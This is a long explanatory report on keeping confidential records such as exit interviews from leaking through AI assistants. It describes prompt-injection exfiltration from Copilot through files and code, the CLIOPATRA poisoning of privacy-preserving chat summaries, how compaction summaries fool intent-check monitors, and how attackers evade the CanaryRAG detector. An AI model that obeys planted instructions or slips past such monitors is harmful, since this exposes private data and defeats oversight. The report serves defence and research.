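The attack through files worked without anyone opening the file Copilot had made. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that Microsoft's servers sent the data out while processing the file, one to eight minutes after the chat ended, so a monitor that watched only the chat would have missed it. The code attack broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, this sandbox has no network traffic in or out.

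Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, after Varonis had announced the fix for SearchLeak. That fix apparently closed one way of reaching the Bing relay but left another open, and Microsoft then took at least twelve weeks to close the second.

The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring, but a victim would have had trouble noticing these leaks. Copilot also stayed within the user's permissions, so filtering documents by those permissions would not have helped.

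### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an agent can leak data in this way if it combines three things:

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written;
3. a way to communicate with the outside.

The theft requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents it. The company can't remove just one of the first two, because the exit interviews are both. It can remove the third, because an analyst who wants to read about themes needs only plain text on a screen. The assistant can do without images, live links, email and internet access.

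A general office assistant can't give up so much. Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such an attack by closing the channel it used. That works until the product gains another channel. In ReLeak, Copilot's abilities to create files and run code both became channels. Taler recommends checking every approved site for features that fetch addresses supplied by a user, and cleaning an answer before the browser displays any of it. The attack through files suggests that limits on outbound traffic should also cover every program that later handles the agent's output.

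Companies also sell filters that try to recognise hidden instructions. Willison is suspicious of these products and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker can send more than one email, and if each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one in twenty getting through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Planted text can still change the answer after the outbound channels are closed. The leaver's paragraph could make the assistant omit complaints about a certain manager, or quote a colleague's interview to an analyst who should see only themes.

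### Does this action serve the task?

Some agents need an outbound channel, for instance to email the finished theme report to the head of HR. The system then has to check whether each action serves the user's task. Because the analyst's request is honest, it is a good standard for judging the agent's actions. The analyst asked for themes, and sending interviews to a stranger does not help produce them.

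Several systems make this comparison, including MetaPermit and IntentCap, the permission systems described earlier. Progent uses the request to write a list of permitted tools and arguments before the agent acts. AlignmentCheck, an auditing tool, compares the agent's latest action with the user's message. Guardian, the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, compares calls that would change something with what the user has authorised. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) tested AlignmentCheck on 40 banking tasks in which planted text asked for a payment to an attacker. AlignmentCheck flagged the payment in 38 of them.

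Such a check can miss a leak that involves no tool call. In the attacks that used images, Copilot only wrote an answer, and the user's browser made the outbound request. So the check also has to treat displaying an image or live link as an action.

It also becomes less useful when the user lets a document decide what the agent should do. If someone asks an agent to do whatever a landlord's notice says, paying the account in the notice serves the task, even if an attacker wrote the notice. Guardian approved the attacker's call in 2 of 33 trials with this kind of request and in none of 18 other trials. An analyst who asked the assistant to "follow up on anything the leavers wanted" would likewise let any of the 200 leavers direct what it does.

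### When the agent's own summary replaces the request

These checks depend on identifying what the user asked for, which is hard in a long conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Codex and in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message, the type of message these checks search for the user's request.

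In the main example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new policy that allows exactly one payment, to the attacker.

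To isolate the cause, the researchers varied what Progent read as the request in the banking tasks:

| What Progent read as the request | Policy contained the attacker's account | Policy allowed the attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| A short message asking the agent to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, repeated | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The model's summary | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
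| The short message, with the summary labelled as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The text of the summary was identical in the last two rows, so its position made the difference.

GPT-4o mini, now an old model, wrote those summaries. Newer models handled planted commands more carefully. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's account in 220 summaries but marked it as suspicious in 219 of them, and Progent then rarely authorised a payment to it.

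The newer models did much worse when the attacker planted a false fact instead of a command. In this test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice and put a different account number in it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. When an agent acted under the summary-based policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

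A better summariser could not fully solve this, as Fei and colleagues prove. Let p_L be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged notice. Let P_L and P_A be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. If nothing but the text itself shows who wrote what, then:

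p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if forged notices look exactly like genuine ones and 1 if the two never look alike. The inequality holds because the system must treat identical texts the same way, so it can favour genuine notices only to the extent that they look different from forged ones. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A planted command is easier to catch because genuine notices don't contain commands addressed to an AI.

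The remedy is to give the check and the agent different texts:

1. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives.
2. At compaction, it copies the tagged messages word for word and records their number and order. The agent still gets the summary.
3. Before anyone writes a new policy, a gate verifies that the list is complete, unaltered and in order. It passes only those messages to the policy generator. If the verification fails, the policy permits nothing.

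An attacker can therefore block the agent's work but can't add anything to the request. In 40 episodes under attack, the agent completed seven of the attacker's actions when the summary served as the request, and none when the gate supplied the request and the agent only read the summary. Labelling the summary as a tool result also stopped all the attacks in those episodes, but it discards the user's earlier messages. In the rent test, the resulting policy allowed a payment to anyone, because the final request did not say whom to pay.

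Existing products are in less danger than the 91% suggests, for two reasons. First, Progent normally writes its policy once, at the start of a session, so later summaries can't affect it. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request because the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks under the fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 under a new one. Second, Guardian has attributed these summaries to the assistant rather than the user since 15 October 2026. When the researchers rewrote a stored summary to include a pending payment, the earlier version of Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 trials and the later version in none.

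The gate also can't help if the user relies on the notice for the account number. In that case, the system has to verify who sent the notice.

### CLIOPATRA: a leak inside the summary

In the attacks so far, the agent sent data somewhere it should not have gone. Planted text can also make the agent include private data in a summary that it sends to the intended recipient.

Anthropic has a system for studying how people use its assistant, Claude. *Clio* (2024) presents it as a way to find patterns across millions of conversations while preserving privacy. It has much in common with a job that turns exit interviews into themes:

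1. A model describes each chat in a sentence or two and leaves out personal information.
2. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size.
3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. A model acting as auditor rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

In *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of this system. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the target has discussed with the assistant. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's so that the system groups them together. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions that lead the summarising model to include the target's medical history in its summary.

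The minimum group size offers no protection, because the attacker supplies the rest of the group. If the minimum is 50, 49 planted chats plus the target's chat will meet it. A tracker attack on a database gets around the same rule by padding a query with other people's records, whereas here the attacker writes the records used as padding.

The researchers hid each of 100 invented medical chats among 1,000 real chats on other subjects. They counted only the cases in which the attacker could find the right group and read a disease in its summary:

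| Models running the system | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

For comparison, a model that guessed the disease from only the age, gender and symptom was right for 22% of all targets. The attack's advantage is that the attacker knows which answers to trust.

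The 65% comes from Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not designed for. The Claude figure is closer to Anthropic's own system, though it comes from older models (Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5). The attack gets harder as the collection grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's group. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers were always correct, so a few people remained fully exposed.

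Annamalai and colleagues gave the automatic auditor 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. It gave more than half of them the top rating because they contained no names or places and because, by its reasoning, age and gender are common information.

### Whether the Clio audit answers the attack

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. By their account, the company acknowledged the overall risk and commented on how feasible such an attack would be. It said it was exploring restrictions on access to Clio and better filtering of sensitive content in both the descriptions of single chats and the group summaries.

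Access has since widened. In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a pilot in which outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR designed studies of about 250,000 conversations each. They received only group summaries and counts. Anthropic hopes to expand the programme. It has also renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights".

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a privacy audit of the pilot. A laboratory at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the published summaries. It could not identify any, but it did link one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

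Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations. It called this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker wouldn't know when to act, because Anthropic publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a group, and get past both the automatic auditor and the staff who read every summary.

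Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because an outside researcher knows a study's design in advance and could plant chats or tell a friend how to. They also point to reports of malicious actors who routinely send huge numbers of conversations to Claude. To address human review, they built a version of the attack that disguises the leaked disease as part of a harmless request. With the Claude models, this version worked almost as often as the original, and only about 15% of the summaries still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms. They did not test whether reviewers would notice anything.

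The Imperial team's audit looked for leaks in summaries that already existed, so it could not show what would happen if someone planted chats before the summaries were written. Anthropic's analysis covers outsiders who plant chats and researchers who design malicious studies, but not a researcher who does both.

Anthropic has the better argument about how likely the attack is to succeed against a chosen person. If a study samples 1 in 1,000 conversations, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. Planting more chats would not raise the 1 in 1,000 chance that the target's own chat is sampled.

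The company with the exit interviews has no such protection, because its theme report covers all 200 people and each of them wrote part of what the model reads. If the report is a table of counts, a planted paragraph could at worst make a number wrong. A written summary could include a colleague's words, so someone would have to check it before the analyst read it.

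## Checking whether the answer is a summary or a copy

Once the assistant has drafted an answer, the company's software can compare the draft with the interviews behind it before the analyst sees anything. The company can examine a draft more reliably than it can judge the analyst's motives, and the comparison works the same way whether the analyst was after the transcripts or a planted paragraph misled the assistant. The hard part is deciding what to compare, because a good summary also resembles its source.

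### Length and copied phrases

Summarization researchers were measuring copying long before it became a concern for AI agents. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million news articles with summaries written by journalists and editors, and described each article-summary pair with three numbers. Here, |A| is the number of words in the source and |S| is the number of words in the summary.

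The compression ratio is the number of words in the article divided by the number in the summary, or |A| / |S|. The average article in the collection has 659 words and the average summary has 27, a ratio of about 25.

The other two numbers concern copied fragments. The software reads the summary from left to right and, at each point, marks the longest run of words that also appears in the source. If a fragment f has |f| words, then:

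Coverage = Σ|f| / |S|

Density = Σ|f|² / |S|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the summary, so long quotations count for much more than scattered words. A 10-word summary with one fragment of three words and another of four has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. If the same seven words formed a single fragment, coverage would stay at 0.7 but density would rise to 4.9.

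Compression is the weakest of the three measures for this purpose, because even a nine-word sentence about one person's illness is a hundred times shorter than the 900-word interview it came from.

Coverage becomes useless when there are many sources. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) reports that coverage rose as more articles on the same event were added, until nearly every word of a summary appeared in at least one of them. Two hundred interviews of 900 words each contain 180,000 words, so even a genuine theme report would have a coverage close to 1.

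Density is more reliable, but it depends on the raw length of each fragment. *PeerSum* (2022), a paper on a collection of academic peer reviews and their summaries, notes that a single long technical term can raise density. If many leavers complained about the "regional customer account management system", each mention of those five words would add 25 to the sum, as much as 25 scattered words. The company could reduce both problems by comparing the draft with each interview separately and ignoring phrases that appear in many interviews.

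Even a high density doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Some of the news publishers wrote summaries almost entirely in new words, while others lifted whole sentences. Grusky and colleagues also asked people to rate 60 summaries from each of several systems, and no system beat simply copying the article's first three sentences. Today's systems would surely do better than those from 2018, but the raters evidently didn't mind a copy. Copying matters in the exit interviews because the company promised departing employees not to pass on their words. The same density in a summary of the staff handbook would be harmless.

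### ROUGE-L on one sentence

The measure that most leakage studies use is ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed for scoring machine-written summaries against human ones. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a source of m words and an answer of n words:

Recall R = LCS / m

Precision P = LCS / n

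F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is the share of the source that the answer reproduces, and precision is the share of the answer that comes from the source. F combines them with equal weight here, although Lin's formula allows unequal weights.

This invented sentence from one of the interviews has 15 words: "I left because my manager ignored my requests for help when my father was ill." The table scores five things the assistant might write, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

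| Version | Text | LCS | Recall | Precision | F | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same sentence | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| Light paraphrase | She left because her manager ignored her requests for support when her father was sick. | 9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| True summary | Some people left because they lacked support from managers. | 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
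| Clauses swapped | When my father was ill my manager ignored my requests for help, so I left. | 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 5.2 |
| Full paraphrase | Her boss wouldn't help while her dad was sick, so she quit. | 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The light paraphrase shares nine words with the source in the same order: left, because, manager, ignored, requests, for, when, father, was. Its F is 2 × 9 / (15 + 15) = 0.60. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5, a common cutoff, would stop the copy and the light paraphrase but allow the true summary, as the company wants.

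The filter would also let through the version with its clauses swapped, although 14 of its 15 words come straight from the interview. The LCS includes only words that appear in the same order in both texts, so it counts "my manager ignored my requests for help" and drops the rest. Lin acknowledges this weakness. Density easily detects the rearrangement, so there is good reason to use both measures.

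The full paraphrase reveals the father's illness and the complaint about the manager, yet it scores lower than the true summary on both F and density. Any cutoff on either measure that blocked the paraphrase would therefore also block the summary. Both measures miss translated or re-encoded text in the same way.

Padding the answer can also get copied text past the filter. If the assistant copies the 15-word sentence into a 100-word answer and nothing else matches, recall stays at 1.00, but precision falls to 0.15 and F to 0.26. In *LeakDojo*, which tested attacks with disguised commands, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured leakage by recall, reasoning that extra text around a leaked passage does not make it any less leaked.

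Recall has the opposite problem, because the LCS allows gaps. A very long answer will contain many of a sentence's common words in the right order by chance, so recall is safest when used with a measure of unbroken runs of matching words.

Oddly, the output filter in *LeakDojo* blocked answers by F-score rather than recall, with a cutoff of 0.5. After the check on requests, leakage was still 11% to 60% of the maximum, depending on the attack. The output filter lowered this to between 3% and 30%, a reduction of 42% to 72%. That is useful, but a lot of leakage remained, and the choice of F-score may explain some of it.

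The choice of cutoff is unlikely to matter much for detecting crude copying. When Zhang and colleagues varied the recall threshold for counting a leak from 0.3 to 0.9, most of their results barely changed. They explain that a model tends to copy whole passages if it obeys the command and copies nothing if it refuses. The cutoff matters when an answer partly overlaps with the source, as in a short quotation or a close paraphrase, and an analyst's ordinary requests are likely to produce many of both.

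### Why closeness in meaning doesn't settle it

If word matching misses paraphrases, the natural next step is to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, as a retrieval system does with its chunks, and the software measures the angle between the two. For vectors a and b:

Cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The exact scores depend on the embedding model, but most models would place the full paraphrase close to the original sentence.

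In *KFS-RAG*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked a question-answering system twice, once with its original documents and once after a model had paraphrased the entire collection. Paraphrasing cut the leaked text's ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording, from 0.91 to 0.40, but similarity in meaning fell only from 0.92 to 0.71. A filter that blocks text with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 would pass the average leak from the paraphrased collection, even though that leak keeps most of the original meaning.

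A meaning filter would catch more of those leaks, but it would also catch correct answers. Someone who asks what the staff handbook says about parental leave should get an answer very close in meaning to the handbook, so more accurate answers look more like leaks. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems in *LeakDojo* whose answers were more faithful to the retrieved passages also tended to leak more under attack.

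Xie and colleagues, who built the CanaryRAG detector, conclude that similarity in meaning cannot separate authorised use from a leak because "the distinction lies in intent rather than observable meaning". If they are right, checking the output still requires judging the user's intent, which it was supposed to avoid.

They are right about systems in which every user may learn what the documents say and the owner only wants to stop someone from copying the whole collection. In those systems, a single faithful answer looks the same whoever asked for it. The exit interviews are different because the analyst is allowed to see themes but not individual stories. Anyone can tell, without knowing who asked, that "Some people left because they lacked support from managers" describes a group and "Her boss wouldn't help while her dad was sick, so she quit" describes one woman. Neither ROUGE-L nor cosine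 similarity measures that difference, so the company would still need to count the people behind each statement.

### CanaryRAG: a marker that should never appear

CanaryRAG borrows an idea from software security instead of measuring similarity. A program keeps a known value, called a stack canary, in memory beside data that an attacker might want to overwrite. An attack that overflows into that data usually changes the canary first. The canary doesn't prevent the overflow, but the program stops when it detects the change.

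In a retrieval system, the canaries are random strings that mean nothing and have no use in any answer. The detector works like this:

1. The retrieval system fetches passages for the user's question as usual. The software inserts the markers into the passages, by default at the start of sentences. The stored documents stay as they were.
2. The main model answers the question from the marked passages. A model that is using the passages to answer has no reason to repeat the markers, but one that is copying them out tends to copy the markers too.
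3. The software watches the answer as the model writes it. It holds back each block of text until it has checked that block together with the next one, so that a marker split across two blocks can't slip through. If a marker appears, the software stops the answer.
4. At the same time, a smaller model receives the user's request inside an instruction to reproduce a marked passage, markers included. Nobody sees this second output, which Xie and colleagues call the oracle path. Here the markers should appear.
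5. If too many markers are missing from the second output, the software raises an alarm. In most settings it tolerates one missing marker.

The second output, or probe, deals with requesters who know about the markers. They might ask the model to omit odd strings or change the form of the text to make the visible answer look clean. But the probe contains the same request, so the same wording tends to remove or garble the markers there too. To beat both checks, the request has to hide the markers in the visible answer and leave them intact in the probe.

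CanaryRAG's detection rate depended on where it placed its markers. With markers only between passages, it detected 88.4% of attacks that tried to evade it. Placing markers at the ends of sentences raised this to 93.0%, and placing them at the beginnings raised it to 94.1%. With a marker at the beginning, CanaryRAG also stops the copy before the sentence gets out.

### How much an attacker still recovered

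Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three systems, each with 500 passages. One held conversations between patients and doctors, one encyclopedia text, and one biomedical questions and answers. Small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) wrote the answers.

Two automated attacks, Pirates and RAG-Thief, each made up to 1,500 attempts on every system, using earlier answers to choose the next request. RAG-Thief appears as CopyBreak in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues. The researchers started both attacks with ten prompts on the right subject, because without them CanaryRAG let nothing through and even simple summarising sometimes let almost nothing through, which made the defences hard to compare.

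They compared CanaryRAG with three other defences:

- **Reranking** reorders the retrieved passages by relevance and filters them.
- **Summarising** replaces the passages with summaries before the main model sees them.
- **RAGFort** reorganises the index to keep topics apart and restricts what the model can write.

The table gives the share of the 500 passages that the attacker recovered.

| System and attack | No defence | Reranking | Summarising | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
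|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Pirates | 97.4% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| Encyclopedia, Pirates | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Encyclopedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical, Pirates | 71.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| Biomedical, RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
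| Average, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Computing, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 1.06 | 4.80 | 3.25 | 1.90 |

CanaryRAG did best in every row, and by a wide margin in all but one. Its worst result was 8.8%, or 44 passages. These figures are for an attacker who can continue after every alarm. A company that blocked the account after a few alarms would lose less data.

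The probe nearly doubles the computation, but it runs alongside the main answer, so users waited hardly any longer. Answers to legitimate questions stayed about as good. On the medical system, their similarity to a human expert's answers was 0.515 with CanaryRAG and 0.517 without it.

A second test, on the medical system, measured how often CanaryRAG noticed an attack at all:

| Attack | Watching the answer only | Watching the answer and the probe |
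|---|---|---|
| No attempt to evade | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tries to keep the markers out of the answer | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Changes the form of the copied text | 23.4% | 95.6% |

When requesters alter the form of the text to evade the detector, the probe cuts their success rate from about three in four to roughly one in 20. At that rate, someone trying to extract the whole collection would be frustrated, but someone after a single interview might still get it.

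### False alarms, and honest people who need a quotation

CanaryRAG wrongly flagged 0.08% of honest queries on the encyclopedia, 0.13% on the medical system and 0.15% on the biomedical one. Suppose again that 1 request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt. If CanaryRAG catches 94.1% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.15% of the other requests, 100,000 requests produce about 94 correct alarms and 150 false ones. About 39% of the alarms are correct, compared with 4.3% for the hypothetical classifier that flagged 2% of honest requests.

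The calculation assumes that honest staff behave like the honest users in the test. Xie and colleagues assume that people legitimately quote only public material, such as laws and regulations, and that nobody needs the exact wording of a confidential document. In many offices, though, lawyers and HR investigators sometimes need that wording.

If 1% of honest requests were of this kind and set off the alarm as reliably as an undisguised attack does, they would add nearly 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 requests, and only about 8% of alarms would be correct. Honest requests for translation could also set off false alarms, because translation is one of the changes of form the probe is meant to detect. Some short quotations might go undetected, since a model can repeat half a sentence without the marker before it, but the researchers did not test this.

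The exit-interview assistant fits the assumption fairly well if it gives analysts no quotations. If the company allows an occasional short quotation, it could leave the markers out of a small set of approved quotations and keep them everywhere else.

More seriously for this company, CanaryRAG doesn't protect individual facts. The sentence "Her boss wouldn't help while her dad was sick, so she quit" contains no marker, so the detector wouldn't flag a model that gave it in answer to an ordinary question. The IKEA attack, which uses ordinary questions, would go undetected for the same reason.

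CanaryRAG also depends on a model that the company can trust. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested CanaryRAG and two other detectors on models that a malicious supplier had tampered with before delivery. The detectors cut the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. A company that downloads a model from an unknown publisher can't rely on a detector to stop such an attack.

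### Summarising the passages before the model answers

The company could keep the original text away from the model that writes the answer, instead of checking the answer for copied text. A separate model first summarises each retrieved passage, and the main model receives only the summaries. If the main model is then told to copy everything, it copies only the summaries.

In tests by Xie and colleagues, this defense only reduced recovery to 67% of its undefended level on average, and on the medical system the Pirates attack still recovered 76% of the passages. Their test does not count loose paraphrases, so many of the summaries must have stayed close to the original. Short passages probably explain some of this, since there is little to cut from a two-sentence question to a doctor.

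Summarising also used the most computing of the defences, 4.8 times as much as an undefended system, because a model has to process every retrieved passage separately. CanaryRAG runs its extra model once per request. Summarising made answers worse too. On the medical system, their similarity to the expert's answers fell from 0.517 to 0.485. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang and colleagues also found that a summariser cut leakage significantly but made the answers less faithful to the documents.

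Results elsewhere vary widely. Qi and colleagues found that simply instructing the main model to summarise was the strongest defence at the answering stage. It nearly defeated the random-token attack on the Vietnamese medical collection, but on a Chinese one the attack still copied 36% of the wording, down from 61%. A company can't assume that a figure from one collection will hold for its own.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built a more selective defence, *KFS-RAG*. A small model masks candidate words in the retrieved passages and measures how far the model's predictions change, to find the word that most affects a draft answer. A second model then writes down only the facts connected with that word, and the main model answers from those facts. When attacked, *KFS-RAG* leaked text with a ROUGE-L score of 0.24, compared with 0.91 for the undefended system and 0.40 for the paraphrased collection.

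The answers matched the correct ones as well as before on general questions, but the match score fell from 0.59 to 0.47 on questions that required combining several facts.

A version that picked its words at random leaked about as little as the real one, but its answers to the general questions were less than half as good. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from condensing the text, while choosing the right words keeps the answers useful.

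However, condensing changed the meaning little, and similarity to the source was still 0.71, the same as for the paraphrased collection. A method that keeps the facts most relevant to the question will also keep facts it should withhold if the question is why the warehouse supervisor left.

Any method that condenses one passage at a time can reveal private information about individuals. In the exit interview example, summarising 200 interviews separately produces 200 short accounts, each explaining why a particular person left. An analyst who obtained them would have most of what the company promised to protect. To produce themes instead, the summarising model has to read many interviews together and keep only what several people said.

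## Choosing a response between a full answer and a refusal

Suppose an HR analyst asks the assistant for twenty quotations about workload from the exit interviews, and a classifier flags the request. The fixed rules let HR staff use quotations, so the assistant could supply all twenty, or it could refuse. But in the earlier example, only about 4.3% of flagged requests were extraction attempts, so refusing every flagged request would mostly obstruct people doing their jobs. The classifier would be pointless if the assistant answered them all in full.

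The assistant can also give a partial answer. In the Agent Access Control proposal, Li and colleagues list three ways: give less detail, mask names and other identifiers, or rephrase the content, such as by turning technical secrets into general insights for a collaborator. The company can also add a step before the answer, such as a question, an approval or a wait.

| Response | What an honest requester loses | What a dishonest requester still gets |
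|---|---|---|
| Coarser summary | The quotations, and detail that might explain a problem | The themes, and sometimes a fact about one person |
| Names and figures removed | The means to follow up a case or check a total | Stories that a colleague may recognise |
| Minimum number of people behind each statement | Rare but serious complaints, such as a single report of harassment | Facts about groups, and whatever follows from combining them |
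| Question about purpose | A minute, and some patience | Everything, if a good story is enough |
| Approval by the data's owner | Hours or days | Nothing, unless the owner approves without looking |
| Delay with review | Perhaps the deadline | Whatever the reviewer misses, but later |

A minimum group size has to count people, not passages. One leaver's interview may fill six chunks, and a statement based on all six still describes one person. Even a correct count can fail to protect individuals. If all six people who left the northern team complained about the same manager, "everyone who left the northern team complained about the manager" passes a minimum of five but reveals what each of them said. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI sets a much higher minimum, publishing results from its analysis of chats only when they cover at least 100 users. With 200 leavers, a minimum of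 100 would rule out nearly everything except the most common complaints.

Asking about purpose helps narrow a request, but it is a poor test of honesty. If the analyst says the quotations are for one slide, the assistant can offer three from an approved set, and a liar who gives the same answer gets the same three. When the concern is hidden instructions, the assistant should ask about the action instead, because an honest analyst would have a good purpose but would say no if asked to confirm emailing the interviews to a stranger.

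Delay does little to stop someone who wants one interview and can wait, but it does more against someone collecting all 200 through forty small summaries. If each request takes a working day and must finish before the next one starts, an afternoon's work takes eight weeks, which gives a monitor time to notice.

When possible, the assistant should choose among these responses before it looks at the interviews. If it becomes vague only when an interview mentions an illness, the vagueness reveals the illness, just as a refusal would.

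### An example with costs

To compare responses, the company can put rough numbers on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the requester is dishonest. Then:

Expected cost = p × (cost if dishonest) + (1 − p) × (cost if honest)

The costs below are invented. They treat one full release to a dishonest requester as being as bad as refusing 100 honest ones. With p = 0.043:

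| Response | Cost if dishonest | Cost if honest | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 0 | 4.30 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Limited summary | 2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

The limited summary has the lowest expected loss, at 0.043 × 2 + 0.957 × 0.3 = 0.37. Full release has by far the highest, even though about 96% of these requesters are honest.

The result depends heavily on the loss of 2 assigned to giving a dishonest requester the summary. If such a requester could get more out of the summary, so that this loss rose to 10, the expected loss would be 0.72 and the summary would still be the best choice. At 20, the expected loss would be 1.15 and refusing would be better. The two options break even at about 15.6, so on these numbers a limited summary is worse than a refusal once it does more than about a sixth of the harm of a full release.

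The best response also depends on p, the probability that the request is an extraction attempt. With the original losses, a full answer has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.3%, a refusal when p is above about 26%, and a limited summary in between. An unflagged request in the earlier example, with p at about 0.01%, should get a full answer. A flagged request from an account whose password someone has reported stolen, with p at about 70%, should get a refusal. If the loss from a summary rises to 20, the summary is the best choice only when p is between 0.4% and 3.4%.

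The calculation also treats each request as if it were the only one. If each limited summary revealed something new and did 2 units of harm, fifty of them would do as much harm as one full release. The company therefore has to estimate how much harm the next summary would do, given everything that requester has already received.

### A model as judge, with a person behind it

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose that a language model should make such decisions and pass the difficult ones to a person. They start from task-based access control, which grants permissions for the length of a task, and extend it to tasks for which nobody has written a policy. Their October 2025 design works like this:

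1. An agent submits its goal. The judge, a language model, also receives a list of tools, each with a risk score set by the company, and standing principles such as preferring read-only access.
2. The judge drafts a policy, which lists the tools the agent may use and what it may do with each.
3. It combines the tools' scores into one risk score, R. A simple and cautious choice is to take the highest.
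4. It estimates its own uncertainty about the policy, v, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. If R or v exceeds its threshold, a human security officer reviews the plan. Otherwise the system approves it and issues a short-lived credential.

Either threshold alone triggers a review, so a judge has to send a dangerous plan to a person even when it is quite sure of the plan.

Fleming and colleagues work through two scenarios with thresholds of 8.0 out of 10 for risk (R) and 0.6 for uncertainty (v). In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a hacked database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the backup 7.0, so R is 9.5, and v is 0.75 because the situation is new. An analyst reviews the plan and approves it once, with a credential that lasts about ten minutes. In the second, a business agent wants to count the day's new sales leads and post the number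 in a chat channel. The risk scores are 3.0 and 2.0, v is 0.10, and the system approves the request automatically.

Both scenarios use made-up scores, and Fleming and colleagues ran no experiment. They explain the design's logic but give no evidence of how often a real judge would approve something it should have escalated.

The policy in the second scenario also has a gap. It lets the agent read the leads and post messages but doesn't limit the message to a count, so the agent could post the leads themselves. Taking the highest score misses this risk, because reading and posting are each low-risk and the danger comes from combining them. The exit interviews would present the same problem, because the tool that reads them has one score whether the analyst wants themes or transcripts. The company would have to score the output as well, with themes low, quotations higher and transcripts highest.

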